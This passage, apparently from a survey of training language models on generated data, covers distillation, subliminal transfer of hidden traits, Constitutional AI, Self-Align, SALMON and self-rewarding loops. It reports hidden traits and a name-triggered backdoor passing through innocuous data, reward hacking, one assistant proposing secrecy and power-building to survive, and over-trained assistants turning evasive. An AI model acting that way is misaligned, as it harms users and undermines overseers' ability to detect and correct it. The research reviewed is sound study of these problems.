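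The students' base models were better too. The two smallest Qwen students started from versions specialised in mathematics, and Liu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's pretraining had included question-and-answer text. The distilled Llama 8B, which didn't have a mathematical base, did nearly as well as the Qwen 7B, so specialisation explains only part of the result. The traces, the amount of data, the checking and the base models all differed between the two papers, so comparing the papers can't show how much each contributed.

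Even so, the 2023 finding that students improve mainly on what the data covers still holds. The 1.5B Qwen student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but well below it on the science questions and on LiveCodeBench. It had learned a method for solving mathematics problems, but a small model may have little scientific knowledge to apply it to.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The students described so far learned things that a reader could find in the teacher's answers. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also acquire a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

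van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the design. The researchers give a teacher model a trait, either by fine-tuning or with a system prompt such as "You love owls." The teacher then continues lists of random numbers, and a filter removes anything that isn't a correctly formatted list. A student that starts from the same model trains on these lists and then answers questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" A control student trains on lists from a model without the trait.

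*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that in the original experiment, students trained on the owl teacher's numbers chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the untrained model did. Harmful traits also passed to students. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher to behave badly across many situations, and training on its number lists made students misbehave even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

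The effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a starting model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that the preference for owls did not transfer when the teacher came from GPT-4.1 and the student from Qwen. This is evidence against the idea that the numbers encode the preference in a way any model could learn.

A possible explanation, which *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) raises, is that training on a teacher's output moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, and models with similar weights may share behaviors that the text never expresses. A short calculation shows how this could work. Suppose fine-tuning changes the starting weights by a small amount Δ to make the teacher. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J holds the derivatives of the output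 with respect to the weights. If training reduces the squared difference by gradient descent with learning rate η, the student's first step is

step = η JᵀJΔ, and so step · Δ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student's training step never points away from the teacher's change, even if the input is a list of numbers. If the two start from different base models, Δ is no longer the difference between the student's weights and the teacher's, so the result doesn't follow. The calculation doesn't show how far the student moves or whether the trait will appear. It also doesn't cover teachers that got their trait from a system prompt, since their weights never changed.

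### How robust is the effect?

Follow-up studies have reproduced subliminal learning but found it inconsistent. In the replication by van der Weijden and colleagues, one Qwen student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of completions, against 0.06% for the control student. Yet Qwen students trained on numbers from the elephant, dog and tiger teachers named those animals less often than the control did. Gemma showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral showed almost none. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports the effect in Pythia-160M, a very small base model, so the effect doesn't require a model tuned as an assistant.

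The main challenge concerns LoRA, a cheap fine-tuning method that leaves an original weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains only a correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can have, and α sets its size. Nief, Fu and colleagues varied the rank in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) and found that transfer was strongest at intermediate values, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. Transfer disappeared with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. This is a problem for the calculation above, which should also apply to full fine-tuning.

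Nief and colleagues also found that the effect usually required the same system prompt in training and testing. One Qwen student trained with a ChatGPT system prompt named wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt but in only 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. They call the effect a fragile artifact, which is a fair account of how it arises but offers limited reassurance. LoRA is in common use, and a developer who keeps one system prompt throughout will meet the system prompt condition without trying.

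Dubiński and colleagues showed in October 2026 that more complex traits can transfer too. They trained a teacher to count letters in a text, had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and removed anything related to letters or spelling. Training a student on these answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% when LoRA changed only the attention layers in both teacher and student. A control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%.

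A completely new skill was harder to pass on. When the task was to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a student trained on the teacher's text learned only the answer format. It learned part of the skill when the researchers trained it on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens. Its predictions then explained 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. All the students in these experiments were trained with LoRA, so the results don't resolve the objection based on full fine-tuning.

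### What a filter can catch

Filters for self-generated data are applied to the text, but subliminal learning shows that a trait can pass through text with nothing wrong in it. In the replication by van der Weijden and colleagues, a simple classifier scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, at distinguishing the panda teacher's number lists from the control lists.

Checking the meaning of ordinary prose doesn't solve the problem either. Gisler and colleagues had a teacher with a stated love of dolphins paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, and used a second model to discard any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Students trained on the rest chose dolphins 19 points more often than students trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The increase was 18 points even when every sentence criticised dolphins. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals they tested, dolphins and eagles.

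Filtering might even add to the signal about a teacher's trait. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, the filter discarded 84%, 39% and 68% of a biased teacher's output in three settings, but less than 1% of the controls' output. Which prompts survive could therefore carry information about the trait, even though every remaining example looks clean. The evidence for this is weak, since the trait also transferred in larger models whose data the filter mostly kept. But *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites other work in which the selection of data did transmit hidden traits.

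Because teacher and student must share a starting model for a hidden trait to pass between them, the risk is greater with self-generated data than with answers from another company's model. Alpaca and DeepSeek's students learned from teachers with different base models, so they were less likely to pick up a hidden trait, though they could still copy anything visible in the text. Magpie's smaller generator and its main student do share a base model, Llama 3 8B. Self-Instruct's teacher was unmodified GPT-3, so it had no new trait to pass on. The risk is greatest when developers prompt or tune a model to behave in a certain way, then train the original model on the output.

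Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote the data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) instead recommends comparing the student's internal activations before and after training. Direct tests find only what the testers think to look for. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, and a student trained on its number lists answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts. The student never did so when the prompt had a man's name or no name, so a test without women's names would have missed the behavior.

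## Can written principles replace human labels?

A student model that copies a teacher's answers also copies the values behind them, even if nobody has written those values down. With written principles, people first state in plain language how a model should behave. A model then applies the principles to thousands of cases that people would otherwise have to label. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, showed in 2022 that principles can replace human labels of harmlessness, but it still used more than 135,000 human judgments of helpfulness. Researchers elsewhere then tried to replace the helpfulness judgments too, with some success, although their methods relied on more human work than readers would expect from the headline figures.

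### Constitutional AI: revising answers by a principle

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model they had trained solely to be helpful, using human feedback. Such a model tends to help with harmful requests too. They wanted to make it harmless without having people label harmful answers. They also wanted to avoid the stock refusals that an earlier Anthropic assistant often gave to sensitive questions because crowd workers had rewarded evasive answers.

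In the first phase, the helpful model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response. The software then adds an instruction to criticise the answer and another to rewrite it. Each pair of instructions counts as one principle. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 of them, most about harm in general and some about particular kinds, such as sexism or advice on crime. The software runs four rounds of criticism and rewriting per prompt, drawing a principle at random for each round.

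In one of their examples, the model was asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. It first gave practical tips. It then critiqued its answer for encouraging a crime and noted that petty theft can harm store employees and poorer communities. In its first revision, it advised against stealing and suggested food banks and assistance programs for anyone who couldn't afford groceries.

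The later rounds added little. In the second, the model described its answer as perfect and barely changed it. In the third, it criticised the answer for not mentioning that theft is illegal, although the answer already did. In the fourth, its criticism was that mentioning illegality might be too intense for young children, probably because the software had drawn the principle about children. The final version describes stealing as wrong and hurtful and keeps the advice about food banks.

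Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate, but the first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. The number of principles had no significant effect on harmlessness scores, though a larger set made the revisions more varied. Small models produced less harmful revisions if they wrote a critique first. Large models did about as well when told to rewrite the answer directly, so they evidently needed little more than a request to make it less harmful.

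Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a base model on the roughly 731,000 revisions from all four rounds. To keep the new model helpful, they also trained it on the original model's answers to ordinary requests.

### Constitutional AI: comparing answers by a principle

The second phase follows the InstructGPT recipe, except that a model makes the harmlessness comparisons. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to a prompt. A separate feedback model, usually a base model, reads both along with a randomly drawn principle, such as an instruction to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. It then predicts whether the answer is (A) or (B). The training label is not a simple choice but a probability:

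t = P(A) / ( P(A) + P(B) )

The preference model, which plays the part of InstructGPT's reward model, learns scores r for the two responses by minimising

loss = −[ t log σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − t) log σ(r_B − r_A) ]

This loss is lowest when the gap between the scores equals log(t / (1 − t)). If the feedback model's preference is weak, t is near 0.5 and the two scores should be almost equal. This use of a model's comparisons is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In later self-rewarding methods, the model being trained also acts as the judge.

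Bai and colleagues also tried having the feedback model reason step by step before choosing. This pushed t close to 0 or 1, and the assistant learned to give extreme responses. The formula suggests a reason, since a label of 0.99 calls for a gap of 4.6 between the scores. They got better results by limiting t to between 0.4 and 0.6, which caps the gap at about 0.41.

Principles replaced human labels only for judgments of harm, and a good deal of human labeling remained. The preference model learned from 182,831 harmlessness comparisons by the feedback model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons by people, so people supplied 43% of the total. The helpful model that wrote the first answers, the critiques and the revisions had also been trained on human feedback. Crowd workers wrote 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and the researchers wrote worked examples for the critiques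 and comparisons.

The results supported that narrower claim. In live conversations, crowd workers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than one that Anthropic had trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and it was almost never evasive. But the comparison favoured the new method, because Anthropic told these workers to prefer a thoughtful answer over an evasive one when both were harmless. It had collected the older labels without that instruction, so they rewarded the evasiveness that the new test penalised. Some of the advantage may therefore come from a better statement of what people wanted. That would still favour written principles, since a developer can correct a sentence faster than a dataset.

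Too much training made the assistant answer most hostile prompts with stock reassurance, telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

### Self-Align: principles without a human-feedback model

Constitutional AI needs a model that can already follow an instruction to criticise itself. Sun, Shen and colleagues tried to start from a base model instead in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023). Their method, Self-Align, turned LLaMA 65B into an assistant called Dromedary in four stages.

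The first stage generates instructions from the 175 seed tasks in Self-Instruct and 20 added types of question that a language model is likely to get wrong, such as those that require legal expertise or real-time information. LLaMA proposes topics for each type, then writes instructions that combine a type with a topic.

In the second stage, LLaMA answers these instructions with 16 principles in its prompt. The principles cover ethics, candor, step-by-step reasoning and other qualities of a good answer, and five worked examples show how to apply them. In one example, a user asks who the US president is in 2025. The model's "internal thoughts" include the fact that its knowledge ends in 2021 and a list of the relevant rules by number. Its answer explains this limit and gives the latest information it has. URIAL, a later method by Lin and colleagues, also puts rules in a base model's prompt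 but involves no training afterwards.

The third stage trains the principles into the weights. Let c stand for the principles and worked examples, and x for an instruction. The base model writes its thoughts and an answer y with c in the prompt, and training then minimises

loss = −log p_new(y | x)

The training data omits c and the thoughts, so the new model learns to answer as the old one did when the principles were in its prompt. This technique, called context distillation, removes more than 1,700 tokens from every prompt. Sun and colleagues report that the trained model did better on alignment benchmarks than the prompted model it learned from.

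However, its answers were often too short, and it sometimes recited Wikipedia passages without addressing the question. In the last stage, the researchers therefore prompted the model to write longer answers and distilled them in the same way.

The human-written material consists of 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and 5 worked examples, for a total of 216 items. Sun and colleagues put it at fewer than 300 lines. The count leaves out the prompt for longer answers and two sample conversations added to Dromedary's prompt in one test. Even with these included, the total is far smaller than InstructGPT's data, and none of the training answers came from a human-feedback model or outside teacher.

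The results below are percentages. TruthfulQA tests whether a model's statements about the real world are true, and a second score counts only answers that are both true and informative. In the HHH test, a model picks the more helpful, honest or harmless of two answers.

| Model | TruthfulQA: true | TruthfulQA: true and informative | HHH: harmless | HHH: helpful | HHH: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
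| LLaMA 65B | 57 | 53 | 71 | 83 | 77 |
| Alpaca method on LLaMA 65B | 47 | 47 | 76 | 85 | 79 |
| Dromedary before the last stage | 74 | 57 | 91 | 86 | 85 |
| Dromedary, final | 72 | 61 | 91 | 85 | 83 |
| text-davinci-003 | 60 | 59 | – | – | – |
| Vicuna 13B | 84 | 84 | – | – | – |
| ChatGPT | – | – | 95 | 85 | 87 |

On the HHH test, Dromedary gained 20 points over its base model in harmlessness but only two each in helpfulness and honesty. Sun and colleagues also report that Dromedary beat GPT-4 on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, with 69% correct. But they used a modified method of ranking the options for their own model and took GPT-4's result from OpenAI, so the comparison means little.

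When GPT-4 judged open-ended answers, Dromedary beat text-davinci-003 and Alpaca but lost to ChatGPT and to Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers. The last stage of training improved Dromedary's longer answers but lowered some multiple-choice scores, a drop that Sun and colleagues call a "verbose tax". They also saw Dromedary invent information, which violated its own principles. Developers can use a principle to instruct a model to admit what it doesn't know, but the principle can't give the model the missing knowledge or a reliable way to recognize what it doesn't know.

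### SALMON: a reward model that reads the principles

In Constitutional AI, the principles affect the preference model only through its training labels. If developers change a principle, they have to generate new labels and retrain the model. *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) makes the principles part of the reward model's input. The model computes r(x, y, g), where x is the prompt, y is the response and g is a list of principles in plain text, so developers can change a response's score by editing g.

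To train it, they had their Self-Align model write two responses to each prompt and compare them on each principle. The comparison score is the difference between the log probabilities of choosing (A) and (B), averaged over both orders of the responses because models often favour one position. They also wrote a negative version of each principle. The negative of "concise", for example, rewards a response for avoiding the task.

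Each training item contains a random selection of principles, some of them in negative form, and the principle with the largest score difference decides the label. Suppose response A scores 2.0 higher than response B on conciseness, and B scores 0.5 higher than A on ethics. If both principles are in the list, the label is A. If the software replaces conciseness with its negative, the label becomes B. The same two responses can receive either label, so the reward model can predict the label only by using the principles.

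This gave the researchers an easy way to deal with reward hacking, where a model learns to score well without giving better answers. In early runs, their assistant gave general advice instead of concrete solutions, praised its own answers, and added needless lessons after solving a problem. With an ordinary reward model, developers would have to collect new human comparisons of such outputs. Sun and colleagues instead wrote one extra principle against each habit and kept the same reward model. They call these principles markedly effective, though the main text gives no measurements.

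The resulting assistant, Dromedary-2, is built on LLaMA 2 70B and scored 7.37 on MT-Bench, against 6.88 for Meta's chat version of that model. Meta had used 27,540 human-written demonstrations and over 1.4 million human preferences, while the SALMON paper lists 6 demonstrations and no preferences for Dromedary-2. The assistant scored 6.91 before any reinforcement learning, so a larger and improved version of Self-Align had already matched Meta's model, and SALMON added nearly half a point.

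The zero for preferences is misleading because it counts only new labels. Sun and colleagues first trained their reward model on existing preference data, which included 160,000 human preferences from Anthropic. They also took about 150,000 prompts from public datasets, 90,000 of them from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, whereas the first Dromedary had generated its own instructions. The reward also included a bonus for length, which may have helped the model when GPT-4 judged its answers.

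| | Constitutional AI | Self-Align | SALMON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Model with human feedback on helpfulness | Base model | Base model, tuned with Self-Align |
| Principles | 16 for revisions, 16 for comparisons | 16 | 31, including those for Self-Align |
| Human preferences in training | 135,296 on helpfulness | None | 160,000 from an existing dataset |
| Prompts or seeds from people or existing datasets | 42,496 on harm and 135,296 on helpfulness | 195 seeds | About 150,000 |

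Of these methods, only Self-Align comes close to replacing human labels altogether, and it produced the weakest assistant relative to the leading models of its time.

### How much does the wording matter?

The 2022 constitution dealt mostly with obvious harms such as racism and crime. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked at subtler faults, such as a model stating a desire for power or survival. They wrote 20 specific principles, four for each of five traits, and trained a preference model on comparisons that followed them. They then trained another on the same questions and pairs of responses, but replaced the specific principles with a general one, roughly "do what's best for humanity", chosen at random from nine wordings. Any difference between the two models therefore had to come from the principles.

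Kundu and colleagues tested the preference models on nine sets of questions, most with 1,000 items, by counting how often each model scored a harmless answer above a risky one. The general principle worked nearly as well as the specific ones on several traits. It did worst on a stated desire for self-identity, where the harmless answer scored higher only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less connected to the good of humanity. It seems safer for developers to name any behavior they care about that doesn't follow obviously from a general value.

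General wording had an advantage on harms that nobody had listed. Kundu and colleagues tested preference models on 500 pairs of responses for which four crowd workers had agreed which response was less harmful. A model trained using the general principle and a broader set of questions identified the less harmful response more often than a model Anthropic had trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness.

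The general principle also changed how an assistant spoke about itself. One test question asked what the assistant would do if others might take away something essential to its survival. An assistant trained on the older constitution suggested secrecy, alliances and building up its own power. The one trained on the general principle, along with human helpfulness data, said it would not deceive or harm anyone merely to survive. Kundu and colleagues stress that this shows only a change in what the model says. They also scored these answers using the preference model with specific principles, which, like the assistants, was trained with AI feedback.

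Human labels of helpfulness were still necessary. Without them, the assistant became evasive after about 250 steps of reinforcement learning and recommended consulting human experts instead of answering. With 97,706 human comparisons added, it was as helpful as the model trained on the older constitution and nearly as harmless.

More recent work varies the form of the principles as well as their breadth. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) suggests that constitutions should describe who the model is. A statement like "I am risk-averse" is evidence about a character, so it may extend to situations that its writers did not foresee, whereas "Whenever X, I do Y" is tied to a situation. The same study found that Gemma, an open model from Google, needed more than about 2 million tokens of training to improve, so a short principle can require a lot of generated text before it has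 any effect.

### How companies train on principles now

Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude in May 2023. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that Claude had trouble applying it to new situations. On January 21, 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a document that relies more on explanation. Azar (2026) writes in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the new document moves from rigid rules to reasoning from principles but keeps some hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons.

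Claude's constitution is over 35,000 tokens long, according to Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), or about 20 times the length of the prompt that Self-Align used. Anthropic trains Claude on this text at several stages. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude also uses the document to write training data, including material that helps it learn the constitution, conversations where the constitution might be relevant, and responses that fit the constitution's values. Claude also ranks possible responses. The responses and rankings continue the two phases of the 2022 method. The material about the constitution is an addition, since the original model never had to learn the text of its principles.

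There is some outside evidence that Claude learns the document describing its values. Willison describes how Richard Weiss, a user, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long account of its values that was not in its system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the document was part of its training. Reciting a text doesn't prove that a model follows it.

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment for its reasoning models in December 2024. The method resembles Self-Align but keeps the reasoning in the training data. A model trained to be helpful receives a prompt together with the relevant part of a written safety policy. It reasons about how the policy applies and then answers, and a judge model with access to the policy discards the poor examples. OpenAI trains the model on the remaining reasoning and answers without the policy text in the prompt, so the model learns to recall the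 rules and apply them. In a later reinforcement learning stage, the judge scores new answers against the policy. People write the policy but not the reasoning or the answers.

Researchers outside the large companies can now do similar work. Maiya and colleagues introduced open character training in 2025. A teacher model answers with a short first-person constitution in its prompt, and a student model learns to prefer those answers to its own. The student then writes reflections on its character and holds conversations with itself, which become further training data. Maiya and colleagues gave three open models 11 different personas, which withstood hostile prompts better than personas created by a system prompt alone.

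*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) combines several of these techniques on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The training includes context distillation and reinforcement learning with a judge that scores responses against a constitution. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) applies principles earlier, with a constitution that defines which values pretraining data should affirm. This constitution, written with the help of AI agents, is modelled closely on Claude's.

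### Does the model have to understand the principles already?

In Constitutional AI, the feedback model labeled 182,831 pairs of responses using 16 principles that total about 350 words. The principles are too short to have determined so many labels on their own, so most of the information in the labels must have come from the feedback model's earlier training. One could object that the assistant learned nothing from the principles, and that they merely named a standard of conduct the model had already learned from human writing.

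The evidence supports much of this objection. Bai and colleagues found that larger models were better at identifying the less harmful of two responses. Kundu and colleagues found that the general principle was effective with their largest preference model, which had 175 billion parameters, but not with the 52-billion-parameter one. Developers who want to use principles therefore need a capable model first.

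Training on human labels also draws on pretraining. Principles only have to replace the information that labels add about which behavior people want, and a model's existing understanding helps with that. LLaMA's pretraining data presumably included a great deal about harm, yet the model chose the harmless answer only 71% of the time on the HHH test. Dromedary, with the same pretraining, chose it 91% of the time. A few hundred lines of human writing closed much of the gap between what the model understood about harm and how it acted.

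Common values are a poor test of whether a constitution shapes a model's behaviour, because a model may follow them without one. *It's Just a Small Weapon* reports that gpt-oss-20b already partly followed the paper's rules on honesty, harm and cheating in evaluations. The paper therefore added rules about cheese and about favouring America, preferences the model did not have beforehand. If a model picks up such an arbitrary preference, it must have come from the constitution.

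The objection is harder to answer when a principle is vague. Kundu and colleagues call it a "potentially huge problem" that their general principle leaves the meaning of "good for humanity" to the model. They expect its interpretation to depend on culture, language and the mix of pretraining data. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the result may favor perspectives common in that data, in ways that are hard to detect before release. More detailed principles leave less to the model, but it still has to interpret each word. Human labelers interpret their instructions too, but a developer can hire labelers from different backgrounds and measure how much they disagree, a check that 180,000 answers from one model don't provide.

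### Who chooses the principles?

People also still choose the principles, and so far few people have been involved. Bai and colleagues describe their selection as ad hoc, and the 16 principles in Self-Align came from brainstorming. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) has more authors and credits several Claude models among them, which gives earlier versions of the assistant some part in defining later ones. The technique doesn't favour good principles over bad ones, and one of the personas that Maiya and colleagues trained was malevolent.

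*C3AI* describes Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public proposed guidelines and voted on them. Researchers then used the votes to select guidelines, grouped them and rewrote them as principles. This gave more people a say in the principles, but researchers still influenced the final text.

The best reply is that human labels involve the same choice but make it harder to see. InstructGPT's labelers expressed values in tens of thousands of rankings, which nobody could read through and summarise. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) presents making implicit values explicit as a major goal of the method, because people can then inspect the principles and argue about them. If the document is public, people can object to a particular sentence, although the company that wrote it is free to ignore them.

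A readable constitution doesn't guarantee that the model follows it. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how well models trained with Constitutional AI follow specific principles in their constitutions. Askell and colleagues concede that Claude's behavior may not always reflect the ideals in its constitution. People have to observe a model closely to find such gaps, but Bai and colleagues warned that reducing the need for human feedback makes it easier to release models that people haven't thoroughly tested.

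## Can a model judge its own answers and keep improving?

In Constitutional AI, the model that compared answers stayed the same while the assistant learned from its comparisons. If the assistant judged its own answers instead, it might become a better judge as it improved, and each round of training could build on the last. Since 2023, researchers have run such loops for two to ten rounds. The models got better at open-ended requests, but their skill as judges improved much less, and some loops broke down when training continued for too long.

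### Instruction backtranslation: choosing from human text

An early version of the loop used the model's judgment only to select training data. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) started with passages people had written on the web and had a model write the instruction each passage would answer. For example, a passage on pruning roses might answer "How should I prune my roses?"

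The researchers began with 3,200 pairs of instructions and answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations. They trained one copy of LLaMA to predict the instruction from the answer, and another to predict the answer from the instruction. The first copy wrote instructions for 502,133 web passages, and the second rated each resulting pair on a five-point scale. The researchers then trained LLaMA again on the best of these pairs and the original 3,200. The improved model rated all the generated pairs again, and 41,821 of them, about 8%, made the final selection.

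The method failed without the selection step. When Li and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on unselected pairs, adding more of them did not improve its answers. When they used only the top-rated pairs, its win rate rose steadily as the data grew. The model that rated the pairs was not very precise, but even a mediocre judge could improve the mix because so few pairs were good. In a sample of 250 that one of the researchers labeled, only 20% were of high quality.

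The 65-billion-parameter version had a win rate of 84% against text-davinci-003 on AlpacaEval, which counts a tie as half a win. LIMA scored 63% on the same test. A version built on Llama 2 70B reached 88%, while Meta's chat model, trained on far more human data, reached 93%.

Apart from the seeds, the model supplied only the questions and the ratings, and people wrote all the answers. This limits how far the model can reinforce its own mistakes, because although a web passage may contain errors, the model did not invent them.

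### Self-rewarding: three rounds on Llama 2

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had the model write the answers as well. They tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 Open Assistant examples and 1,630 examples of how to judge an answer. They made the judging examples by having a tuned model write a short justification and a score for each of several answers that people had ranked. They kept its output only if the scores agreed with the human ranking.

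In each later round, the model writes four answers to a new prompt and scores each one three times. The scoring instructions allow up to five points, the first for relevance and the last for an expert answer that fits the request perfectly. The software averages each answer's scores and pairs the best answer with the worst, or drops the prompt if their averages tie.

The model then trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model. If y⁺ is the better answer to prompt x and y⁻ the worse one, training minimizes

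loss = −log σ( β [ log( p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

Here p is the model in training, p₀ is the model before the round, σ is the same function as in the reward model's formula, and β, set to 0.1, controls how far p can move from p₀. The loss falls as the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one. The contrast seems important, since Yuan and colleagues found that adding only the good answers did not help.

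| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training data | 4,830 seed examples | 3,964 self-judged pairs | 6,942 self-judged pairs |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (AlpacaEval 2) | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Length of answers relative to round 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| MT-Bench: math, code and reasoning | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench: other subjects | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |

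The first round was ordinary instruction tuning, so only the second and third used the model's own judgments. The gains were still large. When GPT-4 compared the first two versions of the model, the second won 55.5% of the time and lost 11.7%. The rest counted as ties because GPT-4's verdict changed when the answers switched places.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to whether a model can keep improving through its own judgments. Before training on any judging examples, the tuned model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. The 1,630 examples, filtered by human rankings, raised this by nearly 14 points, and two rounds of self-training added only 3 more. Most of the model's judging ability therefore came from human data. Its agreement with human rankings also depended heavily on the prompt. With a different set of five-point instructions, agreement before the judging examples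 was only 26.6%, probably because the model gave many answers the same score.

The longer answers make the win rates hard to interpret because this version of the score did not correct for length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed. Three of them also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote each one, and their votes agreed with GPT-4's, but human readers can favor longer answers too. Between the first and third rounds, the model's accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K and from 35.5% to 31.9% on Natural Questions, so the better-liked answers did not reflect better arithmetic or recall of facts.

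The prompts also relied on human work, because Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta had trained with human feedback, wrote the new ones in the main experiment. In an additional test, Yuan and colleagues showed that the model being trained could write the prompts itself.

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the earlier weak results in mathematics by having the model compare individual steps of a solution and train on the better step, instead of scoring the whole answer.

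### ALMA: ten rounds with 9,000 labels

*ALMA* (Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues, 2024) kept the self-improvement loop going for longer. It started with the base version of Llama 3 8B, 5,000 instruction examples from the public Daring-Anteater dataset, and 4,000 answers that human annotators had scored from 0 to 10. Models trained from this base generated all further prompts, answers and judgments.

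The base model first wrote 100 million prompts, following Self-Instruct. Most were common requests, such as plans for a short trip, so the researchers sorted them into a million clusters and drew each round's 50,000 prompts from different clusters. For every prompt they sampled 200 answers, a third from the latest model and the rest from two models trained only on the seeds. The judge chose the best answer, and the researchers trained the base model again on the seeds and all the answers chosen so far.

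With 200 answers to rank, whole-number scores produced too many ties. Yasunaga and colleagues therefore used the probability p(k) that the judge assigned to each score k:

score = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + … + 10 × p(10)

If the judge gives a 9 with probability 0.8 and a 10 with probability 0.2, the answer scores the weighted average, 9.2. By itself, this averaging raised the judge's accuracy from 67% to 85% on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge can identify the better of two answers. Training the judge on 20,000 of its own scores added less than 2 percentage points.

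The final model almost matched Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had tuned on millions of human annotations. On AlpacaEval 2, its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 22.8%, compared with 22.9% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Across five sets of prompts, GPT-4o gave the final model an average score of 8.22 out of 10 and Llama 3 8B Instruct 8.25.

Most of this improvement came from tuning on the 5,000 seed examples, which raised the base model's score from 4.00, with three examples in its prompt, to 7.94. Ten rounds of self-training added the remaining 0.28 points. These were probably harder to gain than the first few, and they required about 100 million sampled answers and about five days on 512 high-end graphics processors. How much human work the method needed also depends on who or what wrote the Daring-Anteater answers. Yasunaga and colleagues left safety training to future work and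 did not claim to match Meta's model on every task.

### Unsupervised elicitation: labels that fit together

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked whether a base model could label data with no human supervision, not even 4,000 scores. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the model.

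Suppose the data contains claims of the form "answer A is more harmless than answer B", and each needs the label true or false. ICM gives a set D of labeled examples the score

U(D) = α × Σ log p( yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples ) − (number of contradictions)

The sum measures how well the model predicts the label yᵢ of each example xᵢ after reading the other labeled examples. It is high when all the labels follow one idea that the model recognizes, such as harmlessness. By itself, it would also reward labeling everything "true", because such labels are easy to predict. The second term discourages this by penalizing contradictions, such as labeling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" true. α sets the balance between the two terms.

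There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all. The search begins with eight examples labeled at random. It then picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most likely given the other labeled examples, and repairs any contradictions. If U rises, the new label stays. If U falls, the label may still stay, but with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on, which helps the search escape a poor start. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the base model on the finished labels.

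Wen and colleagues tested this on judging solutions to GSM8K problems and claims from TruthfulQA, and on choosing the better of two assistant answers. They also gave the models pairs of blog posts and asked which one a man had written. The table shows the accuracy of Llama models trained on labels from different sources.

| Task | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | Benchmark's correct labels | Human training labels |
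|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K solutions | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% | – |
| TruthfulQA claims | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% | – |
| Assistant answers | 68.0% | 65.2% | – | 65.5% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 77.0% | 80.5% | – |

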